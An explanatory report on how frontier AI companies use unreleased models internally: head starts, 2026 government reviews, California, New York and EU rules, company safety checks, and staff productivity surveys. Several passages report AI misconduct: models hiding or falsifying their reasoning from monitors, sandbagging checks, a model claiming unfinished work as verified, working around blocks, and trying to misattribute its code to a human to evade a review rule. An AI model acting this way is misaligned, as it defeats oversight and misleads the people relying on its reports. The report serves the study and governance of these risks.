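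User feedback may be a weaker reason for general release than revenue, though the interview study has no separate count for it. A company can get some feedback from a few trusted customers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 before launch, but earning as much revenue as these companies need generally requires many more customers.

Withholding a model is also less attractive if the secret won't last. Employees change jobs, spies steal information, and other researchers may make the same discovery independently. A rival that gets a leaked idea still has to build the model, but the idea can help it do so sooner. Some companies have also been more open by habit. Participants contrasted Meta's tradition of publishing its models with OpenAI's more closed approach.

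### Delays caused by the US government in June 2026

Seven interview transcripts mention the possibility that governments would stop companies from keeping powerful research models to themselves. One researcher imagined an FBI raid. In June 2026, the US government instead restricted the public's access to new models.

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit their most advanced models for a security review before release. The final order gave the government up to 30 days for the review, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Submission was formally voluntary, and Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* quotes a passage saying the order created no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

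A review of this kind may not delay a release if government experts test the model while the company finishes its own tests. If they start only after the company has finished, the review adds up to 30 days. That would add little to a gap of several months, but it could double the gap for a model that would otherwise reach customers within a month. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the full period.

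The government went further on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale. It issued an export control directive that suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic said it would have to disable both models for all customers to comply, as Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reported. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day, almost three weeks after the directive.

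The directive behind this withdrawal also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, who would have lost access to the models for their research, as customers did. It did not bar American employees, so Anthropic may have kept partial use. Any head start from those weeks would therefore be smaller than their length suggests.

On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the Trump administration, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to a few government-vetted organisations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). The reported restriction applied to customers, so OpenAI's own researchers could presumably keep using the model. A delay like this costs the company sales but can lengthen its head start.

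OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From laissez faire to licensing* (2026). Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, criticised the system as opaque and "almost vibes-based", as quoted by the business news site PYMNTS. Companies can't plan launch dates with much confidence if they can't predict what officials will approve.

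The administration reportedly completed its framework for these reviews in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Outsiders may be unable to tell how much of the delay for a model released since then came from the government and how much from the company.

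### Models that staff think should stay inside

*AI employees sound alarm*, an Axios report of 24 November 2026 (Mills, 2026), drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said the companies had unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some employees thought researchers could still solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

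The sources were worried about control as well as misuse. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, can teach it to cheat when cheating earns a higher score. Developers have tried to catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. According to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

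Two dozen sources establish that there is a serious debate, but it is hard to know how widespread these views are. Mills does not give the share of staff on each side, and people who are alarmed may be more willing to talk to a reporter. There is better public evidence that the unreleased models are powerful. For instance, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

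OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that its responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models. It added that it might slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. Neither company committed to releasing its strongest models or to keeping them internal. Some employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

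One proposal is for companies to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The release gap of each withheld model would then never close, so a more useful measure would be how far the best public model lagged behind the best internal one. That lag would keep growing if a company released no improved models while its internal ones kept improving. But if the company regularly sold distilled versions that were six months behind, the lag would stay at about six months, even if it never released the original models.

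A company could also sell products that use an internal model for a particular kind of work, such as mathematics or science, without giving customers unrestricted use of the model. Outsiders would get some of the benefits but might not be able to use the model to design a competing one. The company would keep its research advantage and still earn some revenue.

A company would find this policy hard to maintain alone. If a rival released a comparable model, the company would lose both sales and its exclusive use of that level of ability. The policy would be easier to maintain if all the leading companies adopted it, because none of them would then lose customers to a stronger public model. Outsiders would fall further behind these companies, even if the companies gained no advantage over one another.

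## Do laws and company rules restrict use before release?

Laws in California, New York and the European Union place some duties on companies that use their own unreleased models, but none sets a waiting period before staff can start using them. Most of the duties are to write a plan, follow it and report to a regulator. The companies' own checks can keep staff from using a model, and the only check whose length is public took a day.

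The main laws are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can comply with the EU's rules.

| Rules | Duties that don't depend on release | Duties at release | In force | Can they delay staff use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Follow a published plan for managing risk, including risk from internal use; send the state regular summaries; report serious incidents | Publish a report on the model | January 2026 | Only if the company's own plan includes a check |
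| RAISE Act | The same, plus a filed statement identifying the company | The same | January 2027 | As in California, or if the company hasn't filed its statement |
| EU AI Act and Code | Assess and reduce serious risks, if the Act covers internal use | Give the EU a detailed report on the model | August 2025 | Possibly, if the company judges the risk unacceptable |

### California and New York

The main duties in both states apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A company must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model, so it does not have to publish one while only employees use the model.

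Other duties apply earlier. Each company must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk, broadly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover risk from internal use, including the chance that a model evades the company's oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally".

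The company then has to follow its framework. If it has promised a week of testing before staff use, skipping that week could break the law. But neither state sets a minimum standard for the framework, as *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out. A company can promise a short review, or not commit to any fixed length. It can also change the framework later, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

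The company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing. The summaries are confidential, and a model may go from internal use to release without one coming due. With a 42-day gap, like Mythos Preview's, the chance of this is slightly better than even on the three-month schedule.

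California's SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but most categories cover only incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic harm. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models did not have to be reported under the law, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. OpenAI disclosed it anyway. In August the company asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, so that developers would have to monitor them for this kind of attack. That would increase supervision of internal work but would not necessarily delay staff use of new models.

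The final text of New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, contains almost the same duties on internal use. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Companies will have 72 hours to report a critical incident, and will need the state's agreement to report less often than quarterly. A company that breaks its own framework could face a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

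New York also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers the company's identity, owners and contacts, not its models. Once it is on file, the company can give staff each new model without asking for approval.

Illinois has passed a similar law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, concludes that California still has to work out how to respond if AI fully automates AI research.

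### The European Union

The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risk" from the most capable general-purpose models. Pistillo calls it an open question whether this duty covers a model that only the company's staff use.

The Act generally applies when a company places a product on the market or puts it into service, and putting an AI system into service includes supplying it for the company's "own use". That seems to cover internal deployment, but the Act distinguishes models from systems, and its rule on scope for general-purpose models mentions only the market. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) addresses this gap by citing Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. Under that recital, if a company builds its own model into a system and puts the system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. Staff usually use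 a model inside a coding tool that can open files and run programs, and the model and tool together are a system.

Recital 97 also states that the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A company could argue that research on future models is purely internal, but a regulator could reply that the company would have no next product to sell without it.

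Another dispute is over the Act's exemption for AI that a company developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A company might claim this exemption for a model that its staff use every day to run experiments. Kwon and Casper think the claim should fail. They read the exemption as covering systems built for science, such as models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. In their view, using a model to speed up the development of a commercial one is product development.

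The wording supports them when a company intends to sell the model, because the model then has at least one purpose besides science. Their case is weaker for a model the company never meant to sell, such as Anthropic's Model 2, but it would be hard to describe all of the staff's coding and agentic work with that model as science.

Another exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. It helps a company only if everyday use by staff doesn't count as putting the model into service. Kwon and Casper say the key boundaries are untested.

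The Code of Practice mentions AI research more directly, but applies only to companies that sign it. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. When signatories place a model on the market, they must describe how they use it to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Kwon and Casper say that for a model that stays inside the company, regulators mainly receive a high-level account of the company's procedures.

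Signatories also set their own criteria for acceptable risk. The Code could therefore delay staff use if a company judged its model too dangerous, but nobody outside the company has to approve the company's risk judgment first.

### What regulators can't easily see

Kwon and Casper found three gaps in these laws and in a bill before the US Congress: their scope is unclear, assessments fall behind as a model changes, and regulators depend on companies for information.

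Neither state defines "extensive" internal use, which is part of the problem with scope. If staff adopt a model gradually, as they did with Claude Opus 4.6, there may be no obvious day to hold a review.

Models also change between reviews. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the model may be much more capable. But the company decides which changes are large enough to report, and it could treat each one as minor.

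Once a model is on sale, users, researchers and journalists find out what it can do, but regulators don't have that help with an internal model. The summaries that companies send to the states don't have to include the underlying test results, and neither state can independently check the summaries. By contrast, American nuclear regulators keep inspectors at power plants, and drug companies must submit their trial plans before testing begins.

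Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would require developers to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request, and would ban them from deploying a model if they didn't comply. But it defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so the ban wouldn't stop staff from using the model. Officials would also have to know that a secret model existed before they could ask for it. Any delay to the release could also lengthen the time that only the company can use the model, as a delay may have done for GPT-5.6.

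Kwon and Casper suggest several remedies. One that could slow staff down is for regulators to cap the total inference compute a company can use on a new model until it has met its obligations. This would be easier to verify than a rule about "extensive" use, though compute is a rough guide to danger. They don't propose a figure. A low cap might stop a company from giving the model to all its engineers, but the company might not reach a high one before release.

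### The companies' own checks

Anthropic's 24-hour check on Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a company rule that delayed staff use. The company replayed a week of coding requests and looked for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on tests of dangerous abilities. Sandbagging would make the other results falsely reassuring.

The check missed the reckless behaviour that staff later saw in everyday use. A day of testing is poorly suited to finding rare problems. If a model does something seriously wrong once in every 10,000 tasks, a check of 1,000 tasks would miss it about 90% of the time, but staff who gave the model 10,000 tasks a day would probably see it on the first day.

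It is also unclear how far Anthropic could trust the model's written reasoning. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic had accidentally trained Mythos Preview against this reasoning, which can teach a model to leave signs of bad intentions out of it. Anthropic was unsure how much this had affected the final model.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered unreleased models but didn't delay their use, since staff already had Model 2 when the report came out. The report was too early to cover the finished Model 4, which staff were using by October.

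OpenAI introduced a comparable check for Astra. In a policy statement, the company described a "mandatory alignment-evaluation gate before broader internal deployment" and monitoring of everything the model did. Fortune (2026) reported that the August pause in some of the work on Astra was to last until the company had stronger security controls. It is not known how long the check or the pause lasted, so either could have delayed staff by more than the single day at Anthropic.

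In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed alignment tests and close monitoring as the company's approach to internal deployment of its models in general, as well as Astra. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had proposed a stricter requirement that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This could delay the model itself, not only staff's access to it. OpenAI presented the idea as early guidelines and was still working on a framework.

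Google's safety framework also covers internal use. Delaney and colleagues cite its "illustrative" safeguards for high-stakes internal deployments in which a model might undermine human control. These are examples of what Google might do, and they don't commit it to withholding a model from staff for any set period.

### Proposals for disclosure

Charnock and colleagues list the information that companies should disclose about internally deployed models, under the headings of capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Some of it would help outsiders estimate a head start:

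- the share of internal inference compute that goes to these models
- how long the models work without human steering
- the share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews

Companies would also report benchmark scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came first. The examples don't include the date staff began using a model, although a company could publish that date after release with little risk to its secrets.

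Delaney and colleagues' guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sets out a single kind of report that would meet the requirements of California, New York and the EU. A company would report on any internal model that was riskier than everything it had released, whether because the model was more capable, had fewer safeguards or came from a training method that made its goals harder to check. The company would discuss whether the model, or an employee misusing it, had the means, motive and opportunity to do serious harm. It would then have to argue that internal use added little risk beyond that of publicly available systems.

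If a new model overturned the company's previous safety argument, the regulator would get a full update within 14 days. If that period had begun when Anthropic's staff received Mythos Preview, the update would have been due on 10 March 2026. That was four weeks before the first partners had the model, but staff could already have been using it for two weeks.

Companies may object that such reports would give away trade secrets, a concern Charnock and colleagues take seriously. Figures on computing power could reveal a company's strategy, or a new pretraining run long before the resulting model comes out. Details of how staff use a model could give competitors ideas. If one company announced that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, others might hurry to do the same.

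Kwon and Casper propose giving the public summaries or rounded figures, sometimes after a short delay, and giving the details to regulators or auditors bound by confidentiality agreements. The state laws already do part of this by letting companies remove trade secrets from published documents while requiring them to keep the full versions for five years. Kwon and Casper add that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and drug companies routinely handle confidential information, although this requires secure facilities and expert staff.

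Confidentiality does less to protect a company from embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues concede that a regulator may dislike what it learns, but reply that companies benefit from finding problems early. For example, David Rein, a researcher at METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A written summary from Anthropic would probably not have revealed them, because the company didn't know about them.

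### How much time the rules cost

No law is known to have shortened a company's head start by delaying staff use of a new model. Anthropic's check delayed staff use of Mythos Preview by one day, so staff had the model for 42 days before the limited release instead of 43. Anthropic lost less than a day of progress, because staff could keep using older models during the check.

Monitoring may slow research more than waiting does. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. If that applied to all of a company's research computing, progress would be about 8% slower by Greenblatt's formula, a loss of roughly eight days over a 105-day gap. The true loss is probably smaller, since the overhead is unlikely to apply to everything. OpenAI's pauses could have delayed it by days or weeks,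 but there are no public dates to calculate this from.

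## What can staff do with a model that customers cannot, and what have they done with it?

Customers can buy most of the features that help with AI research, including long context, faster responses and large teams of agents. Staff can use a model before it goes on sale, and they can connect it to the systems that train and test the company's other models. Companies have published few measured results from this kind of use. The best-documented case is Google's AlphaEvolve, which cut the time to train a Gemini model by about 1%.

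### Features that customers can also buy

Models read and write text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word each. A model's context length is the number of tokens it can take in at once. The table shows how context length and three other features could help a research team, and what customers get from Anthropic's Fable models, according to Anthropic and *Behold Mythos!*.

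| Feature | Use in AI research | What customers can buy |
|---|---|---|
| Context length | Reading a large codebase or a long experiment log in one go | 1 million tokens with Fable 5 |
| Speed | Less waiting between one attempt and the next | A fast mode for Fable 5.2, up to 2.5 times the normal speed |
| Inference compute per task | Trying and checking more approaches to a hard problem | Five levels of effort with Fable 5 |
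| Parallel agents | Working on many experiments or parts of a program at once | Subagents, which a lead agent directs; Fable 5.2 has coordinated over a thousand in testing |

Staff may have better versions of these features, but there is little public evidence either way. For instance, it isn't clear whether Anthropic's engineers have a longer context or a faster mode than the ones sold to customers. Speed matters most when a person is waiting. In one measurement, Fable 5 took 108 seconds to begin an answer, which would be tiresome for an engineer fixing a bug but would hardly matter for an agent working overnight.

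The evidence on inference compute is better. Charnock and colleagues point out that running a model with more computing power can raise its abilities well beyond what its training alone would suggest. A company could therefore give its researchers a stronger version of a model by running it for longer. In December 2024, OpenAI ran o3 on a puzzle test with far more computing power than any version it later sold used. This shows that a company can run a model at a level customers can't buy, but not that its engineers routinely do so.

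Anthropic's staff ran more than a thousand subagents with Fable 5.2 while testing it, before customers could run agents on that model. Customers can now direct subagents too, although account limits may keep them to smaller numbers. A large team of agents is useful for a job that splits into independent parts, such as updating thousands of files. It helps less when each experiment depends on the result of the last, or when there are only enough chips to run a few of the experiments the agents propose.

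Usage limits are harder to compare. A customer on a subscription can hit a cap, while a developer who pays by the token can usually buy more. An employee might have no cap, or might have to compete with other teams for a fixed share of the chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its computing power, but a company-wide share can't show how much one researcher can use or whether that is more than a customer could buy.

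### Safeguards and the Fable and Mythos pair

Like the first pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 have identical weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its answers. They differ in a product restriction, a limit a company places around a finished model to control what customers get from it.

Fable's restriction consists of classifiers, smaller programs that check requests for sensitive subjects. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model usually answers it. For example, flagged cybersecurity requests to Fable 5.2 generally go to Claude Opus 4.8, and biology requests go to Claude Opus 5. Security teams and life scientists can apply for access with fewer limits.

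These safeguards mostly don't affect AI research. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the more permissive rules for Mythos as mainly about biology and cybersecurity. When the first pair came out in June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that under 5% of sessions, on average, triggered any safeguard. An AI researcher who moved from Fable to Mythos would probably notice little difference, except when testing a model's ability to attack computers or help make weapons.

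Fable 5 launched with one restriction aimed at AI research. A classifier screened for attempts to speed up frontier AI development, such as requests for help with pretraining pipelines, training across many computers, or AI chip design. Anthropic said in the system card that it did not want to accelerate other developers whose models posed similar risks but might have weaker safeguards. Its terms already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but it expected a classifier to work better than the terms alone against the developers most willing to break them.

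At first, users couldn't see this restriction. Fable 5 still answered flagged requests, but Anthropic could make the answers less useful by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or using a small amount of extra training. Developers and researchers were furious when they found out. According to Fortune (2026), critics felt that a tool's users should either get what they ask for or be told that they won't. Anthropic soon made the restriction visible by either sending flagged requests to a weaker model and notifying the user, or refusing them.

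The change mattered for rivals as well as for trust. An engineer can turn to another model within seconds of a refusal, but might build on a secretly weakened answer for days before finding the fault.

Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 300 requests in every million. The effect on frontier developers could still have been large, because very few of Fable's users build frontier models. If those developers sent 1,000 of every million requests, and all 300 affected requests were theirs, the restriction would have affected 30% of their requests.

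But it covered only some of the work that goes into a new model. Anthropic said it should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research, which would leave customers free to evaluate models, fine-tune small ones or study how they work. Anthropic's risk assessment for Fable 5 also covers the risk that the model might undermine research at other large AI developers, as its assessments of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 did. Including that risk makes sense only if Anthropic expected those developers to use the model.

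It is unclear whether the restriction still exists. Anthropic's description of the Fable 5.2 safeguards mentions cybersecurity, biology and chemistry but not AI development. The company may have dropped the classifier or left it out of a short summary. It markets Fable 5.2 for machine learning work, including ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see which parts matter.

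Staff can also use versions that nobody sells, such as the helpful-only version, which Anthropic uses in some tests of dangerous abilities. This version probably adds little to most AI research, since a model that refuses to help with a weapon can still write good training code. It would be more useful for safety research, for example when researchers need an agent that will misbehave on request to test whether their monitoring catches it. There is no public evidence that Anthropic's ordinary engineers have this version, and some of them used the Fable configuration for everyday work before its release.

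For AI research, the legal restriction may matter more than the technical ones. Anthropic's researchers can use Claude to design a competitor to Claude as part of their job, but a customer who does so breaks Anthropic's terms, whether or not a classifier detects it.

### Connection to code, data and training systems

An agent is far more useful to a research team if it can read the team's code, start experiments and examine the results. Without that access, someone has to paste in the material and carry out each suggestion by hand.

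Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes in unusual detail how staff worked with a nearly final version before release. The company had a model score sessions for the value of the work, then picked examples near the median, so the examples should be more typical than the successes in a launch announcement.

In one session, an interpretability researcher wanted to steer a model, which means changing its behaviour by adjusting its internal activity. Claude read the existing code, built new tools, ran the experiment and reported graded results. It also worked out that an outdated key had broken the grading program. Customers can run experiments like this on models whose weights they can download, but not on Claude, because Anthropic doesn't give them access to the model's internal activity.

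In another session, a researcher asked Claude to test how well four model snapshots could write long fiction in a particular style. Claude found the test code, renewed an expired login, installed a missing program and got access to the internal snapshots. It then launched all four runs and improved the error handling after a crash. The work required no new ideas about AI, but it could easily have taken an engineer an afternoon.

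Staff also used Claude on live products, with mixed results. An employee asked Claude to monitor a software update that affected Anthropic's classifiers. Claude searched for only one kind of error and reported that all was well, while 77,000 errors of another kind accumulated. In a different session, Claude tried to attribute its own code to a human, because the company required two approvals for code written by an agent but only one for code written by a person. A permission check blocked the attempt.

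Anthropic looked for such problems in a sample of 886 everyday uses. Some of the most common or serious were these:

- The model stated an unchecked guess as fact in 41 cases.
- It reported work as finished or verified when it wasn't in 16 cases.
- It worked around a block instead of stopping in nine cases.

These counts may be too low, since Anthropic used Claude itself to search the transcripts. These faults also limit the benefit of giving a model so much access, because staff have to check work that looks finished. In several of the published examples, the user found the fault, sometimes only after asking the model twice.

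By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share had been in the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025. Anthropic's engineering therefore relies heavily on Claude, but much of the code may have come from models that customers could also use.

A rival AI company can connect a model to its own systems, though not to Anthropic's. Its engineers could have Fable 5.2 read their training code and start experiments on their chips, as far as Anthropic's terms and classifiers allow. A university group could do the same on a much smaller scale. Anthropic's staff have an advantage over a well-funded rival mainly because their model is newer, not because it is connected to internal systems.

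Trade secrets give Anthropic's staff an advantage over rivals that use the same model. To use Fable 5.2 on its own training code, a rival would have to send that code to Anthropic's servers, where Anthropic keeps requests for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. Anthropic exempts some customers from this and has said it won't train new models on the retained data, but a company might still hesitate to send its best ideas to a competitor. Anthropic's staff can use the model on their most valuable work without that concern.

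### The price of a month of agents

Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens it reads and $40 per million it writes. Rereading costs $0.20 per million tokens, because Anthropic can store the processed text in a cache. The discount matters for agents, which reread the same instructions, code and earlier results at nearly every step.

Suppose an agent works around the clock and takes 2,000 steps a day. At each step it writes 1,000 tokens, reads 2,500 new ones, such as test output, and rereads 200,000 from the cache. The prices for this hypothetical workload are Anthropic's.

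| Activity | Tokens per day | Price per million | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 2 million | $40 | $80 |
| Reading new material | 5 million | $8 | $40 |
| Rereading from the cache | 400 million | $0.20 | $80 |
| Total | 407 million | | $200 |

The agent would cost about $6,000 for a 30-day month, ignoring any charge for putting text into the cache. Without the cache discount, rereading alone would cost $3,200 a day. Fast mode doubles the prices for reading and writing, so an agent that also processed 2.5 times as many tokens could cost up to five times as much per day.

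A hundred agents at the normal speed would cost $600,000 a month, and a thousand would cost $6 million. Most university groups couldn't afford that, but a large AI company could, so price alone wouldn't stop Anthropic's main rivals from using Fable 5.2 as heavily as Anthropic's staff do.

Anthropic doesn't pay these prices when its own staff use its models. It pays for chips and electricity, and it would have to pay for most of the chips whatever it used them for. When it gives staff a thousand agents, it mainly gives up whatever else it could have done with the same computing power.

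If the chips would otherwise sit idle, perhaps at night, that cost is little more than the electricity. If customers are waiting for capacity, Anthropic gives up the $6,000 a month that each agent's share of the chips could have earned. This is true even before a model's release, because the chips could serve an older model. If researchers are waiting, Anthropic gives up the experiments they could have run.

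A company can give its staff cheap access to its models when it has chips to spare, but may have to ration access when it doesn't. A rival that buys the same work from the company always pays the listed price, including any profit margin.

Early access can also mean using a model at its most expensive. Fable 5 launched at around half the price of Mythos Preview. Anthropic later reported that the next version, Fable 5.1, matched or beat Fable 5 on agentic coding tests at roughly half the cost per task. If the computing needed fell similarly, staff using Mythos Preview in February got less work from each chip than customers could get from a newer model a few months later.

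### AlphaEvolve at Google

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, after using it inside Google for more than a year. To improve a computer program, AlphaEvolve has a Gemini model suggest changes, scores each new version with an automatic test, and puts the best versions into the next round of prompts. This works well for problems where a computer can measure success, such as making code run faster.

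Google reported three results that bear on AI research:

- A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing power. Otherwise, that capacity would have gone to waste on machines that had run out of memory, say, but still had free processors.
- A kernel used to train Gemini ran 23% faster than before. A kernel is a small program that carries out a basic operation on a chip, in this case the multiplication of large tables of numbers.
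- The faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

The second and third figures are compatible because the kernel accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time. The improvement would save one day on a 100-day training run. Google also said that optimising a kernel took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work. That may be the more important saving, since those experts are scarce and could work on something else.

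All these figures come from Google. They compare the results with existing methods designed by the company's own engineers, which makes them better evidence than many claims about AI productivity. The job-assignment rule had also been running across Google's data centres for over a year, which is evidence that it works outside the laboratory.

The direct effect on research was still small. If Google had put both savings into research, it would have had about 1.7% more research computing power, and progress would have been only about 0.8% faster by the formula that Tadepalli uses. AlphaEvolve might have found many other improvements that Google hasn't published, but these two would have moved the company ahead by at most a few days in a year.

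AlphaEvolve also shows that a company can keep an advantage after it releases a model. When Google announced AlphaEvolve, the system was running on Gemini 2.0 models that outsiders could already use. Google's advantage came from the surrounding system and having data centres and training code to improve. Another company could have built something similar around a public model, but it would have needed its own tests and code.

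### Codex and its own training

OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, in February 2026. The company said its team had used early versions to debug the model's own training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. Charnock and colleagues cite this account as an example of the general summaries that developers already publish about internal use.

When a model helps debug its own training, engineers take a snapshot from earlier in the process and have it read logs, look for the cause of a failure and suggest a repair. The model doesn't rewrite itself. Finding the cause quickly can be valuable because a training run occupies many chips at once. If a fault stops 10,000 chips and an agent finds the cause three hours sooner than an engineer would have, the company saves 30,000 chip-hours.

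That example is hypothetical, and OpenAI published no figure for the time or computing power that Codex saved in training. One of the few numbers it gave was that the model summarised the main findings from thousands of data points in under three minutes. It didn't say how long a data scientist would have taken, or whether the previous Codex model could have done it as quickly. The case therefore shows that staff used an unreleased model to help train a frontier model, but not that early access made much difference.

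### Fable 5.2 and the software migrations

Anthropic has given even less detail about the software migrations that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 helped its engineers complete before the models launched in November 2026. The company called the migrations "otherwise-infeasible" but did not say how many there were, how large they were or how long they took. The term probably means that the work would have taken too many people away from other projects, though it could mean that engineers had tried and failed.

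The implied comparison is with engineers who didn't have the new model. A better measure of the benefit of early access would compare engineers using the new model with engineers using the best model then on sale, probably Claude Opus 5.5. Test results suggest that the gap between the two models depended heavily on the task. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a test of agentic coding, and Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%. Fable 5.1 scored only 32.4%, so comparing Fable 5.2 with its direct predecessor would make early access look much more valuable.

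The gap was far wider on the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% and Opus 5.5 scored 21.3%. If a migration was more like a long freelance project than a coding test, staff may have had a large advantage over customers while the model was unreleased.

Anthropic reported that in the same period of testing, the models also designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and, in 30 hours, turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. These results aren't AI research. The migrations are closer to it because they may have improved code that the company uses every day.

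Companies may have much better examples that they keep to themselves. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's assessment were meant to avoid helping other AI developers, and a company would want to hide a trick that makes training much faster. But launch announcements favour successes, and a typical session at Anthropic looks more like the fiction test than like a breakthrough in physics.

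## How much faster do staff work with the newest internal models?

In March 2026, Anthropic's research staff estimated that they got about four times as much done with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI. By November, some informally estimated about twelve times as much. Most outsiders' estimates for the spring and summer of 2026 are lower, roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times. METR's controlled trials, which tested outside developers with older public tools, found effects ranging from a slowdown to a speed-up of about a fifth.

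All of these figures compare working with AI to working without it. No public source appears to measure how much faster staff are with an unreleased model than with the best model on sale.

### Anthropic's staff surveys

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. Its most capable available models at the time, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, were also available to customers, so the survey is mainly evidence about public models. According to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*, staff used Claude in 60% of their work and reported a 50% gain in productivity. They would not otherwise have done 27% of the work that Claude helped with. The first item on the questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, was the respondent's name, so employees may have been less frank about a product their company sells.

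The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a lower starting point. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) cites Anthropic surveys in which the uplift for coding rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Counting back from spring 2026 would put the 1.25x figure in about August or September 2025. The August survey gave 1.5x, so the two figures probably come from different surveys or different questions.

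Anthropic surveyed 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Their estimates of the productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%, or an uplift of about 2.5x. With so few respondents, one answer can change the mean a lot. If only one person answered 700%, the mean gain among the other 15 was about 115%. The choice of respondents also matters. Anthropic's survey for the previous model, Opus 4.5, covered heavy users of its coding tool, and their mean uplift was higher, at above 3x.

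The March 2026 poll on Mythos Preview was much larger. Anthropic asked 130 employees from across its research teams how much they produced with the model compared with no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about 4x. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the wording or their own biases. The model had also been available to them for five weeks at most.

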